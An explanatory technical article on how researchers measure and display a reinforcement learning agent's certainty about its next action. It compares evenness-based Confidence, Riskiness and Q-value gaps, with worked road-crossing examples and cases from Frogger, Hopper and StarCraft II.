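# Measuring how certain a reinforcement learning agent is about its next action, and showing it to people

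## What it means for an observation to be certain or uncertain

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. A trained agent doesn't explain its choices, so people who must decide whether to rely on it look for other signs of where it is competent. One sign is consistency, since an agent takes the same action nearly every time in some situations and many different actions in others. Researchers have measured this consistency under the names "execution certainty" and "confidence", and have tried to put the results to use with human users.

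### The basic terms

Suppose an agent has to cross a road. It starts on the near pavement, and at every step it must move north (towards the far pavement), south, east or west. These four moves are its *actions*.

The *state* is the full condition of the environment at one step, which here means the agent's position and the position and speed of every car. The *observation* is what the agent receives at that step, and it may leave out part of the state. Suppose the road-crossing agent receives only whether a car, the edge of the screen, or nothing is close by in each of the four directions. It then gets no information about cars further down the lane or the speed of nearby ones. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), a review of more than 250 papers, makes the same distinction between state and observation. Many authors do not, including the inventors of execution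 certainty, who write "state" for whatever the agent receives.

After each move the environment returns a *reward*. Suppose reaching the far pavement earns 100 points, a collision loses 100, and every other move loses 1. The agent's goal is to collect the most reward over the whole crossing, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With a factor of 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth.

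A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from an observation. A deterministic policy gives one action for each observation, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability, and the agent picks its action at random according to those probabilities.

Many agents derive their policy from *action values*, or Q-values. The Q-value of a move is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it makes that move now and follows its policy afterwards. For example, suppose the agent is in the last lane with no cars anywhere, and its policy after this move is to head straight for the pavement. Moving north ends the crossing, so its Q-value is 100. Moving west or east loses a point and leaves the agent one move from the pavement, so each has a Q-value of −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89. Moving south also loses a point but leaves the agent two moves away, so its Q-value is −1 + 0.9 ×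 89 = 79.1.

The agent does not start out with these figures. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, it begins with arbitrary estimates and corrects them after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the observation, a the move, r the reward, s′ the next observation and γ the discount factor. The term with "max" is the highest Q-value available after the move, or zero if the crossing is over. The learning rate, α, sets how much one experience changes the estimate. If the estimate for north starts at 0 and α is 0.1, the first successful crossing raises it to 10, the second to 19 and the tenth to about 65. An agent that has seen an observation only a few times therefore has poor estimates for it, even when the right move would be obvious to a person.

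The agent's behavior depends on both its Q-values and its rule for choosing moves. A greedy agent always takes the move with the highest Q-value. An agent that follows a softmax rule takes each move with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. With the four values above and a temperature of 20, the softmax agent goes north about 40 percent of the time, east and west 23 percent each, and south 14 percent. With the same values and a temperature of 1, it goes north more than 99.99 percent of the time.

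### Execution certainty and what it was for

Execution certainty is how strongly an agent's actions after a given observation are concentrated on a few of the available ones. Suppose the road-crossing agent has observed a car to its west and nothing elsewhere 100 times. The observation is certain if the agent went north 97 of those times, and uncertain if it went north 30 times, east 28, south 22 and west 20. The label applies to a particular agent over a particular period of its history, so the same observation can be certain for one agent and uncertain for another.

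The idea grew out of a workshop paper, *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning through Introspection* (Sequeira, Yeh and Gervasio, 2019), which proposed searching an agent's record of interaction for moments that might help a person understand its behaviour. One intended use was to identify circumstances in which the agent might need advice. The journal paper *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) developed the framework and tested it on human viewers. The framework measures execution certainty, along with how often the agent met a situation and how favourable the situation was. It rates each state by its certainty "with respect to action execution", using a formula for how evenly the actions are spread.

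The phrase "with respect to action execution" limits the definition to how predictable the agent's action is. The framework has a separate score for how predictable the next observation is once the agent has moved. For example, an agent may always go north from a given spot, but sometimes arrive safely and sometimes be hit by a car.

Sequeira and Gervasio treat an observation with scattered actions as an opportunity to ask a user for help, or as a part of the task that needs more training. In their example, an agent commanding a group of units in a combat game meets a larger opposing force than any it met in training, and its probabilities over actions even out. They add that people mostly want explanations for unusual behaviour, which is another reason to pick out such moments. Observations with concentrated actions show a user where the agent's behaviour is predictable. The larger aim is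 to help people understand where an agent is strong and where it is weak, so they can decide which tasks to delegate to it and what to fix before deployment.

*IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) later extended the analysis to agents whose policies are neural networks. It kept the first two purposes, asking for guidance and finding sub-tasks that need training, and renamed the measure Confidence.

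### Two questions in one word

"Confidence" and "certainty" can each refer to how reliably an observation produces one action or how reliably that action is the right one. A tally of past actions measures only the first. For example, if a designer mistyped the reward so that the road-crossing agent lost 100 points for reaching the far pavement, the agent could learn to turn back at the last lane every time. Its execution certainty there would be perfect even though turning back was the wrong action.

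The 2020 paper contains a real case not far from this. Sequeira and Gervasio trained three agents on Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river, jumping from log to log until it reaches a lilypad. One of them, the "fear-water" agent, lost 10,000 points for a death in the river, twice what it could gain by reaching a lilypad. For the other two the same death cost 200. The fear-water agent also started with low Q-values, which gave it less reason to explore. In 2,000 test games it never died in the river and never reached a lilypad. Cars ended 3,604 of its 6,000 lives and the limit on moves ended the rest. Its avoidance of the water was completely consistent, and for the task its designers had in mind it was wrong. (Consistently refusing one move is weaker than consistently choosing one, and much of this agent's other behaviour did vary.)

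Sequeira and Gervasio move from consistency to skill when they describe certain observations as parts of the task that the agent has learned well. Their figures lend this some support. By the cut-offs they chose, the best of the three agents had 33 highly certain observations out of the 348 it met. A second agent, which could see cars from too far away and crossed the road too cautiously, had 10 out of 390, and the fear-water agent had 2 out of 194. The agents' average game levels, 4.6, 2.0 and 1.0, follow the same order. But these are three agents in one game, with different vision or different rewards, so the figures show only that consistency and skill can go together. Elsewhere in the paper, Sequeira and Gervasio say that they make no direct claim from their analyses about faults in the training or the policy.

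A measure that addresses the second question has to use outcomes. *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios* (Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter, 2022) uses an agent's Q-values to estimate the probability of success, and explains a simulated robot's actions to people in those terms. When two moves both have a high probability of success, an agent may alternate between them and be right each time.

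### Why an agent varies its action

A greedy agent with fixed estimates and no memory always takes the same action after the same observation. Sequeira and Gervasio note that highly deterministic behaviour leaves no uncertain moments to find. Actions vary when the policy is stochastic, when the agent also uses a memory of earlier steps, or when the record includes a period when the agent was still learning. Their own record includes such a period because it pools 2,000 training games and 2,000 test games for each agent. This variation can have at least four different causes, and whether help or more training would be useful depends on the cause.

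The most obvious reason for uncertainty is that the agent has not learned what to do. If a road-crossing agent has had cars on both sides only a few times, its estimates for the four actions are rough, and each new experience can change which is highest. The fear-water agent seems to be an example. It learned early to keep off the logs, so it gathered little experience there, and Sequeira and Gervasio found its actions on the logs very uncertain. Both remedies fit this case, since a person could advise the agent and practice would improve its estimates.

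Several actions may also be equally good. When a car blocks the way north and the agent cannot stand still, stepping east or west lowers the score by one point either way, so the agent loses nothing by picking between them at random. A person asked for help at this moment could not give a useful answer, and further training would have no mistake to correct. The same is true when every move is equally bad.

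An observation can leave out information the agent needs. In Frogger, the cars get faster from level to level, but the frog's observation includes only whether a car is near. Moving north ahead of that car may be safe at level one and fatal at level four, so the agent's estimate of the move's value rises and falls with experience, and its preferred move can change as a result. More training on the same observations will not reveal the car's speed, but a memory of where the car was one step earlier might, and a person who can see the whole screen could help. An agent with that memory would move ahead of slow cars and sidestep fast ones. It would then appear uncertain in a tally of its moves for each observation, even though every move was correct.

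Finally, the training may reward variety. An agent has to try different moves to discover good ones, and several widely used algorithms encourage this by adding to the reward an "entropy bonus" that is larger when the action probabilities are more spread out. A road-crossing agent trained this way may drift east now and then on an empty road, because the bonus exceeds the point it loses by the detour. Softmax exploration has a similar effect without any bonus. The Frogger agents began training at a temperature near 20 and finished near 0.05, so some of the variety early in their record comes from the training procedure. The designer can remove this kind of variety by having the trained agent take its most probable move, rather than by giving it advice or more practice.

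Users who only want to predict the agent's next move have little need to know why its actions vary, since varied actions are hard to predict whatever the reason. Someone deciding whether to step in or retrain the agent does need to know, and counting its actions doesn't reveal the reason. In the best Frogger agent's most uncertain situations, for example, the frog is on the road, trapped by cars near the edge of the screen. The agent may have seldom been in that position and learned little about it, or every way out may have been about equally bad. Cars also enter from beyond the edge, where the frog cannot see them coming, and half of the recorded games come from training. Any of these four factors could have produced the same spread of moves.

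## Certainty as concentration: how few actions an observation leads to

Ranking observations by execution certainty requires a measure of how concentrated the agent's actions are. Sequeira and Gervasio compute one from n(s), the number of times the agent has received observation s, and n(s, a), the number of times it then took action a. The agent can keep both counts while it plays. Dividing n(s, a) by n(s) gives the frequency p(a) of each action.

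### From counts to evenness

Entropy is the standard measure of spread for a set of frequencies:

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

Each action adds its frequency multiplied by the negative logarithm of that frequency to the entropy H, and an action the agent never took adds nothing. The entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, ln N, if the agent takes all N available actions equally often. Dividing H by ln N gives the evenness, which runs from 0 to 1, and low evenness means high execution certainty. The ratio comes from ecology, where it is called Pielou's evenness index and ecologists use it to measure how evenly a community is divided among species.

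Suppose the road-crossing agent has received one observation 100 times and went north 90 times, east 5 times, west 3 times and south twice. The four terms of the entropy are 0.095, 0.150, 0.105 and 0.078, which add up to 0.428. Dividing by ln 4, which is 1.386, gives an evenness of about 0.31. After a different observation, the agent went north 40 times, east 30, west 20 and south 10, so its entropy is 1.280 and its evenness is about 0.92.

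Rare moves have a large effect on this measure. In the first example the agent departed from its usual move only ten times in a hundred, but those ten moves account for more than three-quarters of the entropy. Evenness is therefore close to 0 only when the agent almost always makes the same move. In their Frogger experiment, Sequeira and Gervasio called an observation certain if its evenness was at most 0.1, which with four actions means that the most frequent action makes up at least about 97 percent of the moves. They called an observation uncertain if its evenness was at least 0.85. The first example falls between these cut-offs, as did most of the observations each Frogger agent encountered. The best agent had 8 uncertain observations, the agent that saw cars from too far away had 13, and the fear-water agent had 14, although it encountered the fewest observations of the three.

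### What the counts include

These figures depend on which period of the agent's history is counted. Sequeira and Gervasio let the method's user choose. In their own study, they pooled the training and test games, arguing that the training record preserves situations that were hard to learn.

During the test games, however, the temperature was so low that the agents effectively always took their highest-valued action. If the Q-values no longer changed, each observation led to a single action throughout testing, except where the top actions had almost exactly the same value. Nearly all the variety in the pooled counts must then come from training.

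Pooling the training and testing counts makes the evenness depend on how often the agent meets an observation after its policy has settled. Suppose that during training the agent met an observation 1,000 times, went north 400 times and made each of the other three moves 200 times, and from then on always went north. The evenness of the training counts is 0.96. If the agent meets the observation another 1,000 times in testing, the pooled evenness falls to 0.68, and if it does so 9,000 times, to 0.21. The final policy is the same in all three cases. A low pooled evenness can therefore mean either that the agent settled on an action early or that it met the observation many times after settling.

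The designers' exploration method also affects the counts. Two of the Frogger agents started with every Q-value at 5,000, the reward for reaching a lilypad. When a move turned out worse than that, its value dropped below those of the untried moves, so the agent went on to try those. The fear-water agent did not start with these high values, so a difference in evenness between it and the others partly reflects the starting values.

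A user who cares only about the agent's present behaviour can count the test games alone, or replace the counts with the policy's own probabilities. Sequeira and Gervasio mention the second option for algorithms that learn a policy directly. These algorithms output a probability for each action at every step, so evenness can be computed from a single observation, even one the agent has never seen. The counts and the probabilities can disagree for an agent that remembers the speed of cars, since its probabilities may be concentrated at every step even though its counts are spread out.

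A greedy Q-learning agent's action probabilities are all 0 or 1, so the user has to construct others. For the four Q-values from the last lane of the road, the softmax rule gives an evenness of 0.95 at a temperature of 20 and below 0.001 at a temperature of 1. Sequeira and Gervasio also suggest computing the evenness from normalized Q-values. If that means dividing each value by the sum of all four, the evenness is above 0.99, even though the agent would go north every time.

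### Why a few visits look like certainty

Counts are also unreliable when there are few of them. The measured evenness tends to be too low, which makes the agent look more certain than it is. After one visit, the agent has taken only one action, so the evenness is 0 whatever the policy.

Suppose the agent picks among the four moves at random with equal probability, so the true evenness is 1. After two visits, there is a 1 in 4 chance that it made the same move twice, which gives a measured evenness of 0. Otherwise it made two different moves, which gives 0.5. The average is 0.375. It rises to 0.66 after four visits, 0.88 after ten and 0.99 after a hundred, approaching the true value from below.

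The cause is the curved shape of the entropy formula. By chance, some moves come up more often than their probability and others less often, and these accidental differences make the counts look more concentrated on average than the policy is. For a larger number of visits, n, the size of the error follows from a short calculation. If the frequency of an action misses its true probability p by an amount δ, the entropy changes on average by −E[δ²]/2p. For n independent visits, E[δ²] equals p(1 − p)/n. Adding up over all N actions gives an average shortfall of

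(N − 1) / 2n

which does not depend on how the probabilities are distributed, as long as none of them is zero. With four actions, the evenness comes out too low by about 1.08/n, or roughly 0.01 after a hundred visits.

This bias makes the measure less useful to a designer looking for places to add training. An agent has had the least practice with rare observations, but a list ranked by evenness tends to place them among the certain ones. Requiring a minimum number of visits would remove the worst cases, and printing n(s) beside each score would help readers spot them. In the Frogger study, the problem was probably small for the best agent, because only 8 of its 348 observations had 150 visits or fewer. For the fear-water agent, 35 of 194 did.

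Counting does not work for an agent that observes images. An agent that plays the video game Breakout, for example, may receive four consecutive images of 84 by 84 pixels as one observation. Almost none of these observations recurs exactly, so nearly all would have a count of one and an evenness of 0.

### The Confidence score

Neural-network agents usually have observations of this kind, so the later measure uses the policy's own probabilities. Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it for an agent in the strategy game StarCraft II. Sequeira and Gervasio then built it into the IxDRL toolkit. At each step the toolkit computes

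C = 1 − 2J

where J is the evenness of the probabilities that the policy gives for the current observation. The rescaling puts Confidence on the same range as the toolkit's other measures, from −1 when all actions are equally likely to 1 when one action is certain.

With probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, Confidence is only about 0.38. It is not the probability of any event, and a user who sees "confidence 0.38" could easily conclude that the agent is in doubt, when it will take its favourite action nine times out of ten. Two simpler measures are the highest action probability and the margin between the two most probable actions. (The toolkit computes a rescaled version of this margin under the name Riskiness.) The three can rank the same observations differently:

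| Action probabilities | Evenness J | Confidence C | Highest probability | Margin between top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.89 | −0.79 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.92 | −0.85 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The second and third rows have the same highest probability. Confidence is much higher for the second row because the agent has ruled out two of its four actions. The margin is higher for the third row because the two remaining actions in the second row are equally likely.

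The highest probability is the easiest to interpret, because it is the chance that an observer who always predicts the agent's most likely action will be right. It therefore suits a user who wants to predict the next move. Confidence is more informative about how many actions the agent is still likely to take, but it can give the same score to very different distributions. An agent that puts 0.81 on one action and splits the rest evenly over the other three also scores about 0.5.

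The score also depends on how many actions are available. An agent split evenly between two actions scores −1 if those are its only actions, 0 if it has four and 0.5 if it has sixteen. In general, a score of 0 corresponds to an even split over √N of the N available actions. A threshold chosen for a four-action game therefore means something different in a game with more actions.

### Continuous actions and several actuators

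Many robots choose a quantity, such as how much force to apply, instead of picking from a list. Their policies usually output the mean and standard deviation σ of a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) over the possible values, and draw the action from it. Evenness cannot be computed here, because there is no number N of actions to divide by. The entropy of a Gaussian is also unbounded. It equals ½ ln(2πeσ²), which is 1.42 when σ is 1 and −0.88 when σ is 0.1, and it changes if the designer expresses the force in other units.

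For continuous actions, Sequeira and Gervasio therefore replace J with an entropy-based "dispersion coefficient" that Lubomir Kostal and Petr Marsalek proposed in 2010 for the timing of nerve signals. They don't give its formula, so readers of the paper cannot tell how wide a spread of forces a given score represents. Evenness, the discrete version, treats all actions as equally different from each other, so wavering between north and south counts the same as wavering between two nearly identical commands. A Gaussian's spread depends on the distance between actions, so an agent that varies its force only slightly has a narrow spread.

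Some agents also make several choices at once. A robot may set the force at each of its joints, and the StarCraft II agent gives a separate order to each of four types of unit. The toolkit computes a Confidence score for each choice and averages the scores. If the agent controls one joint very consistently but varies widely on the others, the average can obscure that consistency. The average is also a poor measure of how predictable the whole action is. If the agent gives each of four unit types its most probable order with probability 0.90, and draws the orders independently, all four get their most probable order only 66 percent of the time.

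### A skilled agent with low confidence

Sequeira and Gervasio tried the continuous version on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. It has a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, and the agent sets the turning force at the three joints between them. They ran the trained agent 1,000 times and recorded its scores at every step.

The agent hopped well and consistently, with a mean reward of 3,415 ± 105 per run, but its mean Confidence was −0.8 ± 0.27, close to the bottom of the scale. Given the purposes the toolkit's designers state for the measure, a score this low should identify an agent that needs guidance or more training, yet this agent performed best of the three in the study. Inexperience is also unlikely to explain the score, since the agent's Familiarity, which the toolkit measures separately, was near its maximum.

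The scores for individual joints make more sense. The agent was more confident about the foot joint than about the other two, and its confidence there rose and fell with each hop, peaking at about 0.3 as the robot prepared to jump and reaching its lowest values in mid-air. Sequeira and Gervasio point out that the foot joint has little effect while the robot is off the ground. So the agent can vary the force there without losing anything. They give a similar explanation for their Breakout agent's low scores, which is that moving the paddle matters only when the ball is about to arrive.

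A system that asked for human help whenever Confidence was low would therefore interrupt this robot mostly in mid-air, when advice about the foot could change almost nothing. The rise in Confidence before each jump is more useful to an observer, because it shows when the choice of force matters.

### Training that rewards spread

The algorithm that trained the Hopper agent's policy, Soft Actor-Critic, gives a further reason for the low average. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, designed it to make an agent succeed "while acting as randomly as possible". The algorithm adds an entropy bonus to the reward at each step:

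r(s, a) + α H(π(·|s))

The temperature α sets how much weight entropy gets relative to reward. Of all possible policies, the best under this objective takes each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q now includes future entropy bonuses. This is the softmax rule again, with α as its temperature.

A simple case shows what this does to a joint. Suppose the value of a force a falls away from that of the best force a* as

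Q(a) = Q* − k(a − a*)²

where k is large if small errors are costly. Then e^(Q/α) is a bell curve with a variance of α/2k. Just before a jump k is large and the curve is narrow. In mid-air k is close to zero and the curve is wide. This fits the pattern that Sequeira and Gervasio saw in the foot joint. But the variance also contains α, and doubling α doubles the variance for every observation while the robot and its task stay exactly the same.

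The scale of the reward also affects how concentrated the policy is, since multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the policy as dividing α by ten. Haarnoja and colleagues varied the reward scale for a simulated walking robot called Ant. With small rewards, the policy became nearly uniform and the robot learned little. With large rewards, the robot learned quickly at first, but its policy then became nearly deterministic and got stuck in a poor solution because it had stopped exploring.

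A later version of the algorithm adjusts α automatically. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), the designer sets a minimum for the policy's average entropy, and the algorithm raises α when entropy is below this target and lowers it when entropy is above. When the agent can observe the full state, the policy with the highest reward is deterministic, so the trained policy should end up with about as little entropy as the target permits. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023), for example, the controller of an underwater vehicle has 18 continuous actions and a target entropy of −18, following a common rule of −1 per action. For a Gaussian, an entropy of −1 means a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the designers had fixed the typical spread before training began.

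The designer fixes the average entropy. In the 2018 paper, the entropy can differ between observations by design, so that the policy can stay random where the best action is unclear and become more deterministic where good and bad actions are easy to tell apart. For an agent trained this way, the differences between its scores are informative, but their overall level is much less so. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) describes the automatic adjustment as holding the entropy close to the target in all situations. To the extent that this happens in practice, the differences between observations shrink.

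Sequeira and Gervasio do not report α or a target entropy for their Hopper agent. Its score of −0.8 is due partly to the training objective and partly to how little many of the forces matter, but readers cannot separate the two effects using the published figures.

Haarnoja and colleagues trained their policies to be random but, when testing them, always took the mean of the bell curve, which generally earned more reward. An agent run this way always responds to the same observation with the same force. Its execution certainty is therefore perfect when measured from its actions, even though it may be very low when measured from its policy. A report of the Confidence score for an agent with this kind of policy should state whether the agent samples its actions or takes the mean.

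### The StarCraft II agent

The StarCraft II agent commands a small army that has to destroy an enemy headquarters. It succeeded in 36 percent of 1,000 runs, lost all its units in 25 percent and ran out of time in 39 percent. Its mean Confidence was near 0, well above that of the Hopper agent, which was far better at its own task. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute the higher score to the strategic nature of the game, in which the agent has to determine which order to give at each step.

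That may be right, but too much else differs between the two agents to isolate the cause. One chooses from a list of orders and the other sets continuous forces, so their scores come from different formulas. Each unit type has more than ten possible orders, so a score of 0 corresponds to an even split over at least three of them. The agents were also trained with different algorithms, and the paper does not state how strongly either training run rewarded entropy. The comparison does show that a user cannot pick the more competent of two agents by comparing their average Confidence.

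Comparing one agent's scores with each other avoids most of these problems. Sequeira and Gervasio searched the StarCraft II runs for steps at which a score was far from the agent's usual range. One example involved the Banshees, aircraft that can fly over obstacles and that the headquarters' defenders cannot shoot down. The agent was normally very confident about their orders, but in one run its confidence dropped suddenly at around step 85. The replay showed that the Banshees had stopped attacking the headquarters and turned back while the ground units started to fight enemy infantry.

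To find out what went with the drop, Sequeira and Gervasio trained a model to predict the Confidence score from 529 features of the battlefield, such as the health of each force and its distance from the enemy. They then used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, to see which features accounted for the low score. These features agreed with the replay, and other steps with very low Confidence for the Banshees followed similar patterns. The researchers suggest that a user could tell the ground units to avoid combat while aircraft are available, or retrain the agent with a reward that encourages this. They did not test whether either change would make the agent win more often.

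## Certainty as a difference in value between actions

The Hopper agent varied its force most in mid-air, where the choice made little difference. Its action probabilities could not show this, because they describe how likely the agent is to choose each action, but not how much reward it would lose by choosing another. An agent's Q-values can be used to estimate that loss. Many researchers therefore use a value gap, the difference between two Q-values after the same observation, to measure certainty or to find the moments that a person should see. They disagree about which Q-values to compare.

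### Three gaps and their definitions

The *action gap* is the Q-value of the best action minus that of the second-best. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, used it to explain why agents with poor value estimates often perform well. In the last lane of the empty road, where the four moves are worth 100, 89, 89 and 79.1, the action gap is 11.

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, a method for choosing clips of an agent's behaviour to show to people, subtract the worst action instead:

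I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

They call this the *importance* of a state. In their example, a car that misses its highway exit can face a long delay, so that decision is important, whereas a turn in a city is unimportant if taking the next one leads to a similar arrival time. The formula comes from earlier work in which one agent teaches another and must choose when to give advice. *From Actions to Words* (2025), for example, still uses it as part of a baseline. But *I Don't Think So* (2021) implements HIGHLIGHTS with the best action minus the second-best, following a 2020 proposal by Huber and colleagues, so "importance" can mean either gap.

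Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, looked for states in which a few actions are worth far more than the rest. They call a state *critical* if the best Q-value exceeds the average over all actions by more than a chosen threshold. The average is the agent's expected return if it picks its next action at random and then follows its policy.

The three formulas can rank the same situations differently. Suppose the road-crossing agent is in the next-to-last lane, and any move towards a nearby car ends in a collision, which is worth −100:

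| Situation | Q-values (north, east, west, south) | Best minus second-best | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last lane, no cars | 100, 89, 89, 79.1 | 11 | 20.9 | 10.7 |
| Next-to-last lane, car to the north | −100, 79.1, 79.1, 70.2 | 0 | 179.1 | 47.0 |
| Next-to-last lane, cars everywhere except north | 89, −100, −100, −100 | 189 | 189 | 141.8 |

With a car to the north, one move is fatal and the other three are safe. The action gap is 0 because east and west are equally good, so it scores this situation lower than an empty road. Best minus worst reflects the danger, but its score is almost the same when three of the four moves are fatal. Best minus average distinguishes between an empty road, one fatal move and three fatal moves.

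Amir and Amir acknowledge that their formula is sensitive to the number of possible actions. Adding an action can widen the gap in value between the best and worst actions but never narrow it, so scores tend to be higher in games with more actions.

A large gap also does not mean that the decision is hard. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied the importance formula to a small version of Pacman in which the player has to eat food pellets. The most important states were those with Pacman right next to a pellet, because eating it is worth much more than moving away. The player should need no guidance in those states.

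### Why small gaps are cheap

Farahmand's explanation assumes that each estimated Q-value is off by at most ε. A greedy agent can then prefer a worse action only if that action's true value is within 2ε of the best action's, because the best action's estimate can be too low by ε and the other's too high by ε. The agent therefore chooses correctly if the action gap is larger than 2ε, and if the gap is smaller, it may choose wrongly but loses at most 2ε in value by that choice. In the last lane of the empty road, errors below 5.5 can't change the agent's move.

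Farahmand proved that a greedy agent's performance loss is at most proportional to ε^(1+ζ), where ε is the largest error in its value estimates and ζ is larger when small gaps between action values are rarer. Halving ε halves this limit if ζ is 0 and cuts it to a quarter if ζ is 1.

The action gap measures how much value an agent loses by making a wrong move once, which can be less than it loses by repeating that move. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an agent that can eat cake or abstain. Eating brings a reward of 1, but half the time it leads to a bad state that the agent can never leave. With the paper's numbers, abstaining is worth 0 and eating once is worth −ε, so the gap is ε. An estimate that is off by ε can make a greedy agent eat, and the same error will make it eat again at every opportunity. By always eating, the agent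 loses ε/(1 − γ/2), which is about 1.8ε with a discount factor γ of 0.9.

Bellemare and colleagues therefore changed the learning rule. Their version calculates the value of eating on the assumption that an agent that eats and stays in the same state will eat again. This widens the gap from ε to about 1.8ε, while abstaining remains the best policy. Two agents can therefore behave identically but have different action gaps because their designers used different learning rules.

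The gaps in value between actions also depend on the length of a time step. In one of their experiments, an agent rides a simulated bicycle and makes a decision every hundredth of a second. A single decision contributes very little to reaching the goal, so the gaps tend to be small even though the task is hard and a fall ends the ride.

### Turning values into a score with a softmax

A value gap is in units of reward and has no upper limit. To get a score between 0 and 1, designers can pass the Q-values through the softmax rule and measure how concentrated the resulting probabilities are. Albelaihi and Altahhan (2026), in *Q(γ_H)*, do this in an agent that keeps several sets of Q-values, each learned with a different discount factor. For each action, the agent takes the average of the highest and lowest of its estimates. It then turns these averages into softmax probabilities, with a temperature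 T, and computes

confidence = 1 − J

where J is the evenness of these probabilities. When confidence is low, the agent gives more weight to the Q-values that look a short way ahead. When it is high, the agent gives more weight to those that look further.

The agent takes the action with the highest combined Q-value, apart from a small share of random exploration, rather than sampling from these probabilities. The score therefore reflects differences in value and does not predict how often the agent will take each action. With only two actions, the probability of the better one is 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)), where g is the gap between their Q-values and T is the temperature. This probability is 0.73 when the gap equals the temperature and 0.95 when the gap is three times the temperature. The temperature thus sets how large a gap must be to count as a clear preference.

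Applying a softmax to the Q-values makes the score depend on the scale of the rewards. Suppose four actions have Q-values of 10, 9, 8 and 7. At a temperature of 1, the softmax probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, which give an evenness of about 0.68 and a confidence of 0.32. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the Q-values become 100, 90, 80 and 70. The evenness then falls to about 0.0004 and the confidence rises to more than 0.999, although the best policy and the risks the agent faces have not changed.

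Multiplying the temperature by ten as well would restore the original score, but then someone has to choose a suitable temperature for each task. Albelaihi and Altahhan used a temperature of 0.25 in all eight of their simpler experiments and 0.1 in those with neural networks. Rescaling the Q-values separately for each observation, so that they always run from 0 to 1, would give values of 10, 9, 8 and 7 the same score as 10, 9.99, 9.98 and 9.97, even though the choice of action hardly matters in the second case. Dividing all the values by one number, such as the range of Q-values over many runs, is safer.

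The score did carry some information in Albelaihi and Altahhan's experiments. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to get up a hill, average evenness fell from 0.96 to 0.80 during training. Episodes with higher evenness took longer, but the correlation was only 0.31, so evenness accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in episode length. Part of that correlation may arise because both fall as the agent learns. A signal this weak may be good enough for adjusting how far ahead an agent looks, but a person deciding whether to take over from the agent would need a stronger one.

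### What is at stake and what the agent does

A value gap measures how much a choice matters, while concentration measures how consistently the agent makes the same move. The table shows two driving situations, each with one agent that always makes the same move and one that varies its moves.

| | Actions concentrated | Actions spread |
|---|---|---|
| **The choice matters** | Cars are close on every side except north. The agent always goes north and survives. | Cars are close on every side except north. The agent goes each way about a quarter of the time and usually crashes. |
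| **The choice does not matter** | Cars are close on all four sides, and every move ends in a collision. The agent always goes north. | Cars are close on all four sides, and every move ends in a collision. The agent goes each way about a quarter of the time. |

Advice about the next move would help only the agent in the upper right cell, and a system needs both measures to identify that case. If it asked for help whenever actions are spread, it would also interrupt the agent in the lower right, where advice comes too late. If it asked whenever the gap is large, it would also interrupt the agent in the upper left, which already makes the right move.

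Soft Actor-Critic links policy entropy to differences in value between actions, since its entropy bonus leads an agent to spread its actions mainly where the choice matters little. Huang and colleagues chose this algorithm for that reason, noting that ordinary training can produce a nearly deterministic policy, under which every state appears critical. They also tried defining critical states by low policy entropy but found the definition based on Q-values more reliable. A policy can gain entropy from the way its environment handles actions. For instance, if a simulator reduces every excessive force to the same maximum, the policy can spread its choices over many excessive forces while the robot does the same thing each time.

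"Does not matter" here refers only to reward. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) examined a simulated taxi whose best and second-best actions belonged to two different but equally good plans. Choosing between them did not affect the reward, but a passenger trying to predict the route would care which plan the taxi followed.

The Riskiness score in the IxDRL toolkit mixes the two kinds of measure. Sequeira and Gervasio describe it as the impact of the worst case, meant to highlight situations where the wrong action can dramatically change the outcome. They say that it is best computed as the best Q-value minus the worst, which is Amir and Amir's importance. But they trained their agents with algorithms that adjust the policy directly, so the toolkit uses action probabilities instead:

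R = 2(p₁ − p₂) − 1

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely actions. This replaces values with probabilities, and it also replaces the worst action with the second most likely one.

If a car is directly to the north and the agent steps east or west with equal probability, Riskiness is −1, its lowest possible value, even though moving north would be fatal. If cars are close on all four sides and the agent always goes north, Riskiness is 1, its highest, even though the agent's choice makes no difference to the outcome.

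Sequeira and Gervasio note that Riskiness will usually be similar to Confidence, but suggest that it may help identify situations in which one action is much less desirable than the others. With more than two actions, the formula is poorly suited to finding such situations. If an agent divides its choices evenly among three of four actions and never takes the fourth, Riskiness is −1, the same as for an even split over all four. Confidence is −0.58 in the first case and −1 in the second.

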